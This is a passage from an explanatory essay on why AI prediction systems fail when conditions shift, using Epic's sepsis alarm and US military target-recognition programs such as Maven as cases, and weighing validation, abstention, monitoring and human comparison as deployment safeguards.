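| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that alone can't explain the change. Even if none of the patients who left had triggered an alert, 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would be 14%. The other seven percentage points must come from additional patients whose scores crossed the threshold.

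The researchers did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have identified people in danger. But hospitals had designed their response to these alerts for bacterial sepsis, which calls for antibiotics, and COVID-19 is viral. The University of Michigan switched them off in April, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained that there were too many alerts.

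### A more complex model that does better

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the tuned model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems while the old version calculated its scores in the background.

| Health system | Share of patients with sepsis | AUC of version 2 | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
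|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the same sites, and the new version did better at every site and every threshold. The new version's AUCs were still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test. The new model is more complex, but this isn't a clean test of complexity, because Epic had also addressed earlier criticisms of its method and allowed local tuning. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the simpler and worse version.

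The new alarm did better where more cases began in the emergency department and worse at the two large university hospitals, which treat more complicated patients. A study of the old version at nine hospitals had found a similar pattern. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the old version performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick.

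A model with a good AUC can still produce enough false alarms to exhaust staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but most studies keep only one per stay, usually the highest. That method gave an AUC of 0.86. When the researchers judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting the alarm for eight hours after each alert, as a hospital might do to spare its staff, lowered the AUC to 0.53, because an early false alarm can silence a later correct one. The study is a preprint from one hospital system, and local tuning would probably have improved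 the results.

### How the base rate changes what an alert means

Most alerts are false partly because sepsis is rare. Let p be the share of patients who are ill (the base rate), s the share of ill patients whom an alarm catches, and f the share of other patients whom it wrongly flags. The probability that an alert is right is then

s · p / (s · p + f · (1 − p)).

An alarm might catch 80% of ill patients and wrongly flag 10% of the others. If one patient in ten is ill, then out of 1,000 patients it flags 80 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are not, so 80 of its 170 alerts (47%) are right. If one patient in fifty is ill, it flags 16 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are not, so only 16 of its 114 alerts (14%) are right.

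Odds make this calculation quicker. An alert multiplies the odds that a patient is ill by s/f, which is 8 here, so odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, and odds of 1 to 49 become 8 to 49. A hospital that knows its own base rate could therefore predict how often its alerts will be right, provided that s and f are the same there as where they were measured. The Boston figures show how badly that assumption can fail. Over all patients, the model caught 62% of cases and wrongly flagged 12.4% of the others, so an alert multiplied the odds by 5. The fifth column of the table applies this factor to each age group, and the last column gives what Tuttle and colleagues found.

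| Age | Share with sepsis | Cases caught | Others wrongly flagged | Alerts right, if the factor of 5 held | Alerts right, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35.2% | 0.8% | 3% | 22.9% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 58.9% | 8.9% | 12% | 15.6% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67.1% | 32.2% | 27% | 13.7% |

Sepsis was ten times as common among the oldest patients as among the youngest, but alerts for the oldest were right less often. The model flagged nearly a third of older people who did not have sepsis, probably because many of them had other illnesses with similar signs. The difference between the age groups was therefore not label shift, in which only the frequency of the disease changes. A hospital with older patients would have been wrong to expect more reliable alerts just because it sees more sepsis.

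### Missiles from a new angle and tanks in the snow

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. Engineers first gave it data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, then data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes him as saying the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

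The 90% in the headline was the program's own confidence in its answers on the new data, not a score from an earlier test. Simpson found the gap between this confidence and the program's actual accuracy more worrying than the low accuracy itself. The network that confidently identified yellow stripes as a school bus had the same fault. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, so he sided with those who think such failures can be repaired. His account is only an anecdote, though. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and he did not say how many test images there were.

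Filling gaps in the training images is harder for an army than for a car company. Defense One points out that pedestrians are easier to photograph from every side than Chinese or Russian missiles, and that armed forces often have plenty of satellite or drone pictures but few other images. Some researchers use artificial images to fill the gap.

Project Maven, the US military's best-known recognition program, began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of the program by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Special forces in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. Later, Maven once detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed, though more than half of its detections at the time were wrong.

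*Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports that in later tests Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's training data came mostly from deserts, and its success rate dropped in other surroundings.

In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven was not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite pictures and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. According to Kraus, by May the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly passing locations to the Ukrainians with Maven's help, and on its busiest day it passed on 267. This supports the engineers who say that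 pictures of the new conditions can fix a model. But the Americans could take those pictures only once the war had begun, and we can't tell from the number of locations how many were correct.

Maven has since spread through every US combatant command. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by the United States in 38 days of the war. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson estimates that adding large language models raised the number of targets Maven can process from 1,000 to 5,000 a day. These figures don't measure accuracy, and Manson warns in the same report that the ability to check targets is eroding.

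On 28 February 2026 a strike destroyed a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. US officials told The New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reporting that points to outdated databases, though some critics blamed too much reliance on AI. If outdated databases were the cause, a better image classifier would not have saved the school, because a program can recognize a building perfectly and still have the wrong record of its use.

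Weapons that find and attack targets without a person are a harder case. Manson says automatic target recognition has not worked well on American drones so far, although an algorithm could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer. Ukrainian drone companies told Military Times that they always leave the final decision to strike to a human operator, according to a report on the Air Force Times website.

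### Five rules for deployment

The table applies each rule to the three clearest failures above.

| Rule | Sepsis alarm, version 1 | Alarm during COVID-19 | Air Force missile test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI out of uncertain situations | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Validate at every site | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Abstain on unfamiliar inputs | Missed | Perhaps caught | Caught only by a check on the sensor |
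| Monitor after release | Caught only with correct diagnoses | Caught within weeks | Caught only after use in the field |
| Compare with people | Caught | Unknown | Unknown |

Gigerenzer's rule of keeping AI out of uncertain situations has the best record in the table because a program cannot fail if nobody uses it. Sepsis clearly counts as uncertain. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making*, call it poorly understood, with an unknown true incidence and no rigorous criteria for identifying it. But the rule would also have kept out the second version of Epic's sepsis program, which in the typical case it caught alerted doctors 1.4 to 7.1 hours before their first relevant order, depending on the health system.

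Gigerenzer would recommend a simple rule instead, and hospitals have tried that. Older sepsis alarms count warning signs such as fever and a fast pulse. Wong, Cao and colleagues note that such early warning systems have not reliably improved patients' outcomes. The 2026 validation concludes, from published results, that Epic's new model predicts sepsis better than several of these scores. Armies have a further difficulty because they can't choose to fight only in stable conditions.

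A milder version of the rule looks more useful. An officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* wants to limit AI to narrow tasks in which people have a good idea of what the result should look like, so that they can question it. People can judge in advance whether a task meets that condition more easily than they can judge whether a world is stable. The milder rule would allow a program to point out possible tanks to an analyst who then looks at the picture, as long as the analyst has time to look.

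Validation at every site would have exposed the flaws in the first sepsis alarm before any hospital relied on it, and shown each hospital where to set the threshold. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of cases at Emory, but Michigan needs 14 to catch the same share. A hospital that copies another's setting may therefore miss many more patients than it expects.

The easiest way to test a model is to let it score patients without showing anyone the results, as the Boston hospitals did. Most of the work is in establishing who really had the disease. Suppose a small hospital admits 2,000 patients a year and 3.3% develop sepsis, which makes 66 cases. The measured share of cases caught then has a standard deviation of up to about six percentage points, by the formula for test sets. A year of silent testing would be enough to expose an alarm that misses two-thirds of cases, but not to choose between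 two similar thresholds. Validation also depends on how sepsis is defined. Epic, for example, used billing codes to define it when validating its first model.

The Air Force experiment worked as a validation test because the program was still experimental. Armies can't run such a test for a place where they are not yet fighting. According to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, the 18th Airborne Corps tested Maven in exercises that progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. The corps had started testing Maven for targeting in 2020, and two years later the algorithms still weren't ready to recognize tanks in the snow.

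A program can refuse to answer when its confidence is low or when the input looks unlike its training data. A confidence limit would probably have let through most of the Air Force program's errors, because the program reported high confidence in them. Measuring how unfamiliar an image looks is better in principle but difficult. A much simpler check would have been enough here. The engineers knew that the data came from a different sensor at a different angle, so the software could have refused any sensor or angle missing from the training data. Such a check would not have caught the fault in the first sepsis alarm, which was in the labels, because the alarm's inputs at Michigan were of the usual kind.

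The second version of Epic's sepsis model already abstains from scoring patients in their first hour unless a blood count result is available, because its early scores were too erratic. That left out between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. At Michigan, the alarm caught 60% of the remaining 69.9%, or only 42% of all cases, before onset. Some of the excluded cases were probably obvious to doctors because the patients were already septic soon after arrival, but the 60% still doesn't measure the alarm's performance across the whole hospital.

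Abstaining also moves the decision to a person, who may be no better placed to make it. When a Waymo in Austin sent a remote worker a question about a stopped school bus, the worker gave the wrong answer.

**Monitoring.** The COVID-19 surge is the one case in which validation beforehand could not have helped. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert had stayed at 9% or 10% for eight weeks. It rose to 11% in the second week after the first case, 15% in the third and 21% in the fourth. An automatic warning set at 12% would have gone off in the third week, about a week before Michigan's nurses got the alerts switched off. Counting alerts takes little work and requires no diagnoses.

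However, a count can stay steady while an alarm is useless, as it did at those hospitals before the pandemic. To monitor accuracy, a hospital needs to know which patients had sepsis, but the alarm can affect which patients are counted as septic. The 2026 validation counted a patient only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues think this effect was small in their study, because the number of sepsis cases didn't rise after the change of model, but they know of no standard solution.

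Relying on monitoring to catch errors is most dangerous in war, where the first sign of an error may be a destroyed school. Monitoring also requires someone with the authority to stop the program, and reports on the Iran war describe the human review of strikes as underfunded.

The Michigan figures allow a rough comparison between the first sepsis alarm and the doctors it was meant to help. If timely antibiotics are a sign that doctors had recognized the illness, the 2,552 cases divide as follows. The first row and first column were calculated by subtracting published numbers.

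| | Timely antibiotics | No timely antibiotics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| No alert | about 1,025 | about 684 | 1,709 |
| Total | about 1,685 | about 867 | 2,552 |

The doctors acted in time in 66% of sepsis cases and the alarm caught 33%. Together they would have reached 73%, if doctors had acted on every alert. The alarm was much worse than the doctors but could still have helped 183 people, as Epic pointed out. To help them, doctors would have had to respond to around 7,000 alerts, nearly 40 for each of those patients. This comparison leaves out the doctors' false alarms, because the figures don't include patients who got antibiotics without having sepsis.

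People also make mistakes, and a program doesn't need to be perfect to be worth using. Sokol and colleagues put doctors' error rates at one or two per cent in visual specialties such as radiology and around 15% in many other areas. Gigerenzer's critics are right to insist on comparing programs with people, but the comparison has to use the same cases. Simpson gave no score for human analysts on the near-vertical missile data, so the 25% he reported shows that the program did badly, but not that people would have done better. Similarly, the analysts' 84% against Maven's 60% applies to the conditions of that test. Snow hides tanks from people too, so a fair test would score both in snow.

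It would also give people only as much time as they will have in practice. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with Maven's suggestions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An analyst working at that speed may not reach 84%. An army that relies on human judgement to correct the program should measure how good that judgement is at the same speed.
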